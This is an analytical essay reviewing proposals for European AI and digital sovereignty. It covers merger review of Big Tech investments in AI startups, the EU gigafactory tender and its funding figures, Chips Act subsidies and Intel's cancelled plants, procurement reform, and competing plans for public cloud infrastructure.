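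Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic over 2023 and 2024 and also supplied it with computing capacity. In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that the deal fell below the thresholds for review, because Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million and the two companies did not together account for 25% of any relevant supply. The CMA therefore never decided whether Amazon had gained "material influence" over Anthropic. Tests based on turnover are badly suited to companies whose importance depends on what they may sell later.

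Microsoft's deal with Inflection, an American chatbot developer, got further in merger review. In March 2024 Microsoft paid $650 million to hire Inflection's key staff, including two founders. The CMA accepted that this could amount to an acquisition, but cleared it because it expected no material loss of competition in consumer chatbots or foundation models. The European Commission planned to invite member states to refer the case to it, but dropped the plan after losing a court case over its review of Illumina's purchase of GRAIL.

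Caffarra wants regulators to consider who controls chips, computing power, data and money, not just current market shares. Under her proposed theory of harm, the "weaponization of scaled complements", a dominant company combines these assets with a startup's technology to occupy a new market before anyone else can, and so extends its existing power.

Caffarra reports that orthodox competition economists want proof of the specific mechanism by which power in one market spreads to another. They also point out that combining complementary assets can be efficient. A startup with a good model but no data centre may need Amazon's data centres, and founders may take more risks if they can hope to sell their companies.

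That reply has merit because every investment by a hyperscaler in an AI startup combines large assets with new technology, so Caffarra's theory, as she states it, would count against helpful deals as well as harmful ones. A narrower test could depend on whether a deal stops the startup from using a rival cloud or gives the investor early access to the startup's products. The Inflection case also only partly fits her complaint, since the CMA did find a way to review the deal and she disagrees with its judgement of the market.

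### Weak enforcement and the AI Act

American technology firms have long claimed that regulation holds back European innovation. The AI Now Institute editors answer that every market has rules, and that Europe's problem was partly its failure to enforce the ones it had. Lax enforcement of data protection let surveillance-based businesses flourish and crowd out alternatives, while lax competition policy let a few companies strengthen their hold on the market.

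Regulators who now regret approving Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp might agree with the editors. But the editors don't show that stricter enforcement would have produced European rivals. It could have left more room for them, but they would still have needed capital, customers and data centres. Other regulations could also still be costly for small companies even where privacy law is weakly enforced.

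The EU has since moved the other way, postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in July 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The delay gives companies more time to comply, but it doesn't change who owns the clouds or chips. If European AI companies grow faster in the next two years, the delay will be only one of many possible reasons.

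### What the gigafactory money counts

The AI gigafactories are the largest test so far of whether public spending strengthens the dominant companies. Ursula von der Leyen presented the idea in Paris in February 2025, as part of a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) provided the legal basis in January 2026. A gigafactory must be able to develop very large models and run them for users. According to the recitals, it is expected to have at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the best-equipped AI factories.

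On 30 July 2026 EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists planned sizes of at least 75,000 AI chips at each of four sites and at least 100,000 at each of the other three. Eighteen member states have joined the purchase, according to european.cloud (2026).

Press reports give very different sums for the programme because they count different things.

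| Sum | What it counts | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| €30 billion | All public and private investment | A target |
| €20 billion | Private investment | Depends on the bidders |
| €10 billion | EU and national money over two phases | Depends largely on future budgets |
| €4 billion | The EU's share of the second phase | Needs agreement on the EU budget after 2027 |
| About €1 billion | The EU's share of the first phase | Committed |

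*Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the split between public and private money. The EU would contribute €1 billion now and €4 billion later, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). Member states must at least match that, which brings the public total to €10 billion. The EU's firm commitment is thus about a thirtieth of the headline figure. Each of the four smaller sites would receive at most €100 million from the EU in the first phase and up to €400 million more in the second, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*.

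Open Future's February analysis also puts EU funding for gigafactories at €4.12 billion. Under the regulation, however, that sum is the most the EU can contribute to EuroHPC as a whole, which also covers supercomputers and quantum research.

On 5 November EuroHPC moved the deadline for one of the two groups of gigafactory sites to 4 February 2027, to give governments time to finish their budget procedures for the national funding. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives 3 December 2026 as the deadline for the other group. Bidders who had already submitted had to resubmit.

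### Who supplies, owns and uses the gigafactories

American companies will design the chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea will make most of them. European.cloud reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. Bidders are encouraged to seek more European control over software and other components, but Creatives Unite's *EU opens bidding for up to seven AI Gigafactories* notes that they need not switch to European-designed processors later. The AI Now editors are therefore right that money spent on chips will go to US firms.

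Private consortia will own and run the sites. The Council of the European Union requires each consortium's coordinator to be headquartered in the EU and under European control. Chip suppliers may join a consortium but cannot lead it unless they meet the same requirements. A public body for each site must approve any change of control that affects the EU's interests, and any access agreement with a foreign company that might raise security concerns.

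The regulation allowed the EU either to pay for part of the machines and own that part for at least five years, or to commit to buying computing time of the same value. Both options limit its share to 17% of the cost of the computing infrastructure. The July call uses the second option, so the EU will own none of the equipment. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes the public buyers as an "anchor customer", whose guaranteed demand should persuade private investors to fund the rest.

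Public bodies, small companies doing private innovation work and certain EU-funded projects can use the EU's share of computing time for free. The EU may also award free time, through a competition, to European projects that develop open frontier models. The consortium sells the remaining capacity under looser rules. According to Open Future, the tender documents open the sites to users worldwide and name hyperscalers as possible anchor customers, especially in the first phase. Such customers may run their own services on the capacity they rent, and those services may fall outside the site's sovereignty conditions.

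### The bet on European demand

Open Future's main criticism is that the companies big enough to fill a gigafactory are largely those the programme is meant to make Europe less dependent on. In February it warned that a shortage of European customers could push operators to lease space to "big players", and that public money would then subsidise those companies' computing. Five months later, the call explicitly allowed such companies to become customers. A Commission impact assessment found that Europe's data centre operators already often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because it brings a faster return.

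The subsidy is less direct than the February warning suggests. If governments pay a fair price for computing time and use it, they are not covering Microsoft's costs for the rest of the building. Microsoft could still benefit, because guaranteed public revenue makes the site cheaper to finance and perhaps cheaper to rent. Operators with too many large customers must present a plan, with deadlines, for finding other customers. No consortium has won a contract, so it is not yet known how much capacity hyperscalers will take.

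Open Future's other criticism is that building for expected demand shapes that demand. If Europe builds seven enormous computing sites, it will have strong reasons to develop the kind of AI that needs them, even if its manufacturers and hospitals would otherwise have chosen a different kind. This criticism is more persuasive than the first because it holds even if every customer is European.

The Commission argues that Europe has no better way to get access to computing on this scale. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, calls that access "a strategic necessity". The new sites would more than double the power of the existing AI factories. In a June 2026 report to the European Parliament, which ABC News quotes, the Commission found that the five largest cloud providers in the EU were all American. It warned that relying on them would continue to expose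 data to foreign governments and put services at risk of interruption.

Cytera (2026) takes a third position in *Europe’s Gigafactory Miracle — or Mirage?*, published by CEPA, a think tank in Washington. He supports more computing power but thinks Europe should not try to make all the technology itself. No country produces advanced chips alone, and American designers depend on Dutch machines, German optics and Asian factories. He therefore wants Europe to strengthen the parts of the supply chain that others need from it. His example is NanoIC, a €2.5 billion pilot line in Belgium where companies and researchers can test new chip technology before mass production. He shares Open Future's worry about demand, since a gigafactory without paying users would waste money on American chips and software.

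### Dependence when access stays open

Cytera's argument poses a problem for the AI Now Institute's case. Europe imports many things without harm, and money spent on Nvidia chips is not wasted just because Nvidia is American. If several suppliers compete and customers can switch between them, the main cost of dependence is the profit that goes abroad. That matters for Europe's growth, but a government might reasonably accept it in return for better tools.

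Rikap, Chander and Gürses would answer that dependence can do damage even if no one cuts off access. A hospital that has built its work around one company's cloud may be unable to leave when prices rise, and it has little say in how the service develops. This is plausible, and it means the difficulty of switching matters more than the supplier's nationality. A European cloud with the same hold over its customers would cause much the same problem, as Rikap says of proposals for a European champion.

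Europe could also lose access to American technology, as the American restriction of June 2026 showed. If the United States stopped exporting chips, those already installed in a European data centre would keep working at least until they needed replacing, but an American company can switch off a model or a cloud service overnight. A gigafactory would therefore protect its users better than a subscription to an American cloud, provided they could run their own models on it.

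Open Future rates Europe's dependence on foreign chips as high and its dependence on the software that runs them as medium to high, because much of that software works only with one company's hardware. Cytera recommends open, interoperable software for that reason. Requiring such software, or limiting how much of each site a hyperscaler may rent, would do more to keep Europe's options open than requiring European chips that nobody can yet supply.

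## What the report would fund instead, and on what conditions

The AI Now Institute's fourth recommendation is conditionality, which means setting requirements that companies must meet to receive or keep public money or other public resources. One such requirement is a limit on how much of a gigafactory a hyperscaler may rent. The institute's contributors also propose funding alternatives, from a public cloud to a full set of European digital infrastructure.

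### The EU Chips Act and Intel

Before it turned to AI, the EU had run one large digital subsidy programme, the EU Chips Act. The Act, in force since September 2023, aimed to mobilise €43 billion for chip research and factories, with private investment to match, and to raise the EU's share of the world chip market to 20% by 2030. In *Lessons from the EU Chips Act on Public-Interest Guarantees*, Silva and Merk (2024) of SOMO, a Dutch centre that investigates multinational companies, present the Act as a warning for AI policy.

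They expected the Act to miss its target, and the European Court of Auditors later agreed. *The EU's strategy for microchips* (2025) cites a forecast of 11.7% for 2030. The Commission controls only about a tenth of the public money, and most of the rest comes from national budgets.

Intel was to be by far the largest recipient. Germany promised about €10 billion towards a €30 billion investment in Magdeburg, after Intel pressed for more than the original offer. Poland offered €1.7 billion for a second plant, and the Commission approved that aid on 13 September 2024. Within days Intel paused both projects. Its new chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, cancelled them on 24 July 2025, telling staff in *Steps in the Right Direction* (2025) that the company had invested "too much, too soon" without adequate demand. In ZEW's *Intel’s Plans Cancelled Just in Time*, Irene Bertschek, an economist at the German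 research institute, thought the aid had been immensely high and welcomed the timing of the cancellation.

The public never learned what Germany had asked for in return. When SOMO filed a freedom of information request, the government refused to disclose any conditions. It argued that disclosure could cause a "loss of trust" with Intel, help other countries attract such companies, and impair the Commission's review of the aid. Silva and Merk found in data on lobby meetings that senior Commission officials had discussed the planned Act with Intel twenty times, about 15% of all such meetings. They found no discussions with trade unions, environmental organisations or other civil society groups.

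Conditions, such as clauses on wages or share buybacks, would probably not have saved the plants, because Intel left for lack of customers. The case for conditions is stronger where a company takes the money. The auditors examined two publicly funded research projects on cutting-edge chip manufacturing and found that the resulting equipment was mainly in use outside the EU. They also examined 14 large beneficiaries, which planned to contribute about €2.65 for every euro of public funding in the 2014–2020 budget period. By June 2024, the figure for the following period was about €1.53.

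Silva and Merk somewhat overstate how unconditional European chip subsidies are. Since 2021 the Commission's rules for large cross-border projects have included a clawback, which lets governments recover aid if profits are high enough. Some subsidised factories may also have to give priority to critical orders in a shortage, though only from 2028. But neither rule protects workers or the environment. The European Court of Auditors found that neither companies nor national authorities had to report the new factories' progress to the Commission, which would make any condition hard to enforce at EU level.

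Companies also receive public support through the tax system, which conditions on grants alone would not cover. Silva and Merk report that the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML received €4.4 billion in tax rebates from 2014 to 2023 and passed 80% of its profits to shareholders. (They give its peak annual profit as €35.7 billion, but that exceeds its sales in any of those years and is probably a ten-year total.)

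### What survived of the American conditions

Silva and Merk compare the EU unfavourably with the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which required applicants to produce a workforce plan covering training, competitive wages and affordable childcare. The government could stop payments or reclaim money from companies that broke their promises. It also gave preference to companies that agreed not to buy back their own shares for five years. Silva and Merk consider this preference too weak, since Intel's board had recently reauthorised up to $7.24 billion of buybacks, and they caution that nobody yet knew how well the government would enforce the other conditions.

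The Trump administration soon reopened the contracts. In March 2025, Axios' *Commerce floats changes to CHIPS Act* (2025) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was looking for ways to target requirements the administration considered "woke", such as childcare. By June he had confirmed the renegotiations, according to Axios' *Lutnick confirms CHIPS Act deals are up for renegotiation* (2025).

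Intel's contract changed most. In a filing that August, Intel (2025) said the government had dropped the remaining project milestones, a share of cash flow above set thresholds, and workforce requirements "except as required by law". In exchange, Intel gave the government 274.6 million shares and an option to buy more under certain conditions. Intel also received about $5.7 billion early. Reuters' *Intel amends CHIPS Act deal with US Commerce Department* (2025) notes that Intel still cannot spend the money on dividends or buybacks. Silva and Merk had found this rule on shareholder payouts inadequate, but it stayed in place while much of what they admired was dropped.

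GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by the auditor of the US Congress, shows how little the new contract requires. The government now counts Intel's six projects as complete once the company has spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs. Intel had already certified that spending, so it met the test the day the contract changed, a month after Tan had announced a further slowdown of construction in Ohio. By April 2026 the government had amended the awards of 14 companies. Nine of them changed their workforce activities, and the amendments included removing childcare requirements.

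In return, the government got valuable shares that let taxpayers benefit if Intel succeeds, which is one purpose of a profit-sharing clause. But the shares give the public little influence over what Intel does. According to I-Connect007's *Intel, Trump Administration Reach Historic Agreement to Accelerate American Technology*, the government has no seat on the board and will, with limited exceptions, vote as the board recommends. A European government that wanted lasting labour or climate conditions would do better to put them in legislation than in a contract that its successor can rewrite.

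### Whether conditions drive investors away

Each new demand may lead a company to invest in another country instead. Conditions also take time to negotiate and check. Chip companies already complain that European approval is slow compared with the pace of technological change, and one evaluation for the German government found that projects had waited four years. If unions and local communities had to negotiate separate terms for every subsidy, approval could take even longer.

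The American record is some evidence against the first worry. By July 2025, 19 companies had accepted awards for 40 projects, most of them under the original rules. As of April 2026, awardees had met every required milestone on time, though some had slipped behind their expected schedules. But the United States also offered generous tax credits, and a small European country with less to spend might find companies less willing. Germany kept its terms secret to protect its position and still lost Intel.

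Private investors set conditions too. In Paris in February 2025, they made their pledges for European AI conditional on the EU "streamlining and simplifying" its laws. Warso cites Leevi Saari's term for this, an "inversion of conditionality". The episode suggests that individual governments are in a weak bargaining position. If the Commission wrote a short list of standard conditions into its rules for approving national aid, companies could no longer play one member state off against another, and they would know the terms before they applied. They could still choose Arizona or Taiwan, so the conditions would have to be worth the risk of losing the investment.

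### Public buyers and the lowest price

Governments can also set terms as customers. Social Europe's *Europe’s €2 Trillion Lever* (2026) puts public purchasing at €2 trillion a year, more than 14% of the EU's GDP. Van Sparrentak and de Heer (2024), in *Public Procurement as a Lever for Change*, want governments to use part of this spending to build a market for European technology. They note that the Dutch government alone pays Microsoft hundreds of millions of euros, and ask what would happen if the Commission and all member states redirected such spending to European infrastructure. A government contract gives a small company revenue and reassures private investors.

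Van Sparrentak and de Heer want sustainability, social standards and privacy to be binding criteria in tenders, and buyers to be free to consider strategic autonomy "rather than being bound by the lowest price". The law does not bind buyers to the lowest price, however. Article 67 of Directive 2014/24/EU, the main EU procurement law, requires them to choose the "most economically advantageous" tender. They may judge this on price alone or also weigh quality, environmental and social aspects, and costs over the whole life of a purchase. National governments may forbid awards on price alone. Amsterdam, which van Sparrentak and de Heer cite as an example, already considers sustainability and privacy when it buys technology.

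Their main complaint is that the directive permits such criteria without requiring them, and a busy official will often find price the easiest choice to defend. The criteria must also relate to what the authority is buying. A hospital can demand encrypted storage, but it cannot easily reject a bidder because of how the parent company makes its money. In 2024, Commission President von der Leyen promised to revise the directive and allow a preference for European products in certain strategic sectors. The Commission put a Public Procurement Act on its work programme for 2026.

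Van Sparrentak and de Heer want binding criteria but also simple procedures, so that small businesses and non-profits can bid. A revision would have to deal with the conflict between these aims, because bidders must prove that they meet every criterion, and Microsoft can afford more compliance staff than a startup can. Public bodies may also build and run their own software, an option the chapter leaves aside. Sanchez-Graells points out in *Resh(AI)ping Good Administration* that procurement rules apply only after an authority has decided to contract out. EU law does not oblige it to do so.

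### Openness and trade

Udbhav Tiwari, then at Mozilla, proposes that public funding for AI require open licensing and public governance. He warns against "openwashing", in which a company calls a model open after releasing only its weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Others can run such a model, but without the data and code they cannot fully check or rebuild it. He therefore also wants public computing power, open datasets and stronger antitrust enforcement.

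Openness alone may do little about concentration. Rikap (2024), in *Europe Needs an EC-Led AI Plan for the People and the Planet*, observes that even Meta, which trains its models in-house, offers them through the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. An open European model could earn those companies money in the same way. Openness also appeals to people who reject the rest of the AI Now programme. CEPA's *What If the EU Was Really Serious About AI* urges Europe to focus on open source and to work with American technology companies rather than "scorn" them.

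Burcu Kilic's chapter is about trade agreements, which can forbid the measures an industrial policy needs. She argues that what companies call "trade barriers" are often these measures, and she criticises Draghi for wanting low barriers to American digital services. Her model was the Biden administration, which had stopped pressing the demands of American technology companies in digital trade talks and consulted unions and civil society.

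Washington no longer follows that model, and the Trump administration has instead used tariffs to win concessions. In a joint statement of August 2025, the EU accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its exports, agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" and said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. Kilic's advice to copy Washington is therefore out of date, but her concern has become more pressing. The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement also limits what Van Sparrentak and de Heer propose, because it commits the EU to giving American suppliers access to many public contracts.

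### Four plans for European infrastructure

Four contributors to the AI Now Institute collection describe what Europe should build, and they differ over who should own it.

| Plan | Ownership | Scale | Cost given | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rikap's public cloud | Public | A cloud that also offers AI and other software, plus foundation models | None | A new European institution, independent of companies and national governments |
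| Francesca Bria's EuroStack | A mix of public and private investment | Cloud, chips, AI, digital identity, data exchange and payments | No separate figure | An independent framework, with few details |
| Francesco Bonfiglio's federation | Existing European providers | Cloud services that work together, later office software | None | One body for standards and one company to sell services |
| Zuzanna Warso's public digital infrastructure | Government or civic participation | Alternatives to clouds, app stores, social media and other platforms | None | Collective |

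Rikap and Bria both want public infrastructure, but their priorities would lead them to spend a budget differently. Rikap puts economic gains second, while Bria wants infrastructure that supports growth as well as public services. Bria would begin with a European Technological Sovereignty Fund that combines grants with equity to finance digital identity, a digital euro and data exchange. Private shareholders will expect a return, so her plan cannot treat revenue as secondary. Rikap's cloud could operate at a loss if taxpayers covered the shortfall every year, but she does not say how large it might be.

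The €800 billion that Bria cites does not answer the question of cost either, since Draghi's figure covers far more than technology.

Warso focuses more on how to tell whether infrastructure is public than on what to build. She asks for three things together: public attributes, meaning open access and systems that work with others; public functions, which support people and institutions such as libraries; and public ownership, meaning that government or citizens help produce, fund and control the infrastructure. These tests are useful because a project can pass one and fail another. An AI gigafactory may give a university free computing time, but it belongs to a private consortium. India's biometric identity system, Aadhaar, belongs to the state and serves public purposes, yet critics say it has excluded vulnerable people from services. Warso also warns that EU programmes fund new projects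 for short periods, while infrastructure needs money for maintenance long after launch.

### Why Gaia-X disappointed

Gaia-X, launched in 2020, was Europe's best-known attempt to reduce the hyperscalers' control of the cloud. Bonfiglio, its former chief executive, says the plan was to connect Europe's many small cloud providers so that together they could match the range of a hyperscaler. In his view, most customers need services they can trust, combine and leave, rather than unlimited capacity.

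He gives several reasons for the failure. Members wanted incompatible things from the project. As an association, Gaia-X could write standards but not make anyone use them. Lobbies inside and outside the group then removed or weakened requirements, and the group lost sight of its main aim of building a working federation. He also blames politicians for deciding how to build the cloud instead of what it should achieve.

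Gaia-X's members included Microsoft and Amazon. Bonfiglio says competition rules required Gaia-X to admit them, and he still thinks it was right to try to beat rivals instead of excluding them. That is in tension with his complaint about internal lobbying, since an open association lets its strongest competitors influence the rules meant to reduce their power. If he started again, he would have a think tank write the standard and a separate company sell services. Outside investors could later join the company.

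Bonfiglio was in charge for most of this period, so his account may favor the management. He says European providers' market share fell from 26% to 10% between 2017 and 2020, but most of that fall came before Gaia-X existed, so it shows the size of the problem rather than how badly Gaia-X handled it.

Bonfiglio's remedies also conflict with those of other contributors. EU competition law requires companies to share what taxpayers have paid for, and he considers this a mistake in a market that a few American companies already dominate. Tiwari and Warso, by contrast, want public money to produce open technology. If Europe funds an open cloud standard, Amazon can adopt it too. That may be acceptable if the aim is to let customers switch, but it does not guarantee European providers any business.

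### The EuroStack and public AI since 2024

The EuroStack has attracted more support than the other three plans. In February 2025 Bria and two co-authors published a longer version with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, and estimated its cost at about €300 billion over ten years. The following month nearly 100 companies and associations, including Airbus and the French cloud provider OVHcloud, asked the Commission for a "Buy European" rule in public purchasing. Cristina Caffarra, who wrote the AI Now chapter on mergers, became a leader of the industry campaign. European cloud companies would be among the first to gain from such a rule, so their support is weak evidence that it would benefit taxpayers.

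The Chamber of Progress, a lobby group funded by American technology companies, has put the cost above €5 trillion. The two estimates can hardly describe the same project. A targeted fund for missing pieces might cost hundreds of billions of euros, while replacing everything Europe now buys from American companies would cost far more. Supporters would need to say which layers they would leave to foreign suppliers.

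Chips are an obvious candidate. CEPA's *Europe Pursues New AI Chip Dream* argues that Europe should build on its existing strengths, because European demand comes mainly from carmakers and industry, which use older types of chip. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is investing in a German factory to serve that market. The Commission has partly accepted the point about demand. A draft of the revised Chips Act that Euronews (2026) saw in May puts more weight on creating customers for European chips, and Tech Policy Press' *The EU's AI Boom Could Undermine Its Own Chip Strategy* expected public procurement to be one of the tools. But CEPA criticises the new plan for also prioritising an advanced chip factory, the kind of investment that Intel abandoned for lack of demand.

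Later proposals for public AI are narrower than the EuroStack. Open Future's *From AI Factories to Public Value* takes as given the supercomputers that the EU is already building and proposes better terms of use. It recommends giving preference to public-interest work, such as open-source development, and funding an open European frontier model, which the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan did not promise. It also calls for an institution to coordinate the effort, similar to the one Rikap proposed but more modest. The gigafactory call of July 2026 partly met these aims by allowing free computing time for open frontier models, but computing time does not pay for the staff, data and maintenance that a lasting model needs.

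### Funding a market without choosing winners

Governments could also pay for things that many companies need and leave customers to decide which companies succeed. For example, besides factory subsidies, the Chips Act funds pilot lines and a shared design platform for small companies. The EU set aside €1.86 billion for the pilot lines, with national governments to match it. The total is less than half of what Germany promised Intel. The European Court of Auditors found this part of the Act "progressing well" despite some delays, while subsidies for new factories moved slowly and the only two cutting-edge factory projects were on hold.

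The same approach to AI would mean paying for open datasets, testing facilities and computing time, and enforcing rules that let customers switch providers. From January 2027, the EU's existing Data Act will bar cloud providers from charging customers to switch. Bria would go further by requiring equal access to digital services and banning companies from owning both cloud infrastructure and the AI applications that run on it. Officials would not have to guess which startup will succeed, and the measures would help customers leave any monopoly, European or American.

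They have limits too. Officials still choose which shared facilities to fund and who runs them, and the auditors noted that few organisations could bid for the pilot lines. A chip factory or frontier model may also be so expensive that only one or two companies can attempt it, in which case subsidising it means picking a winner.
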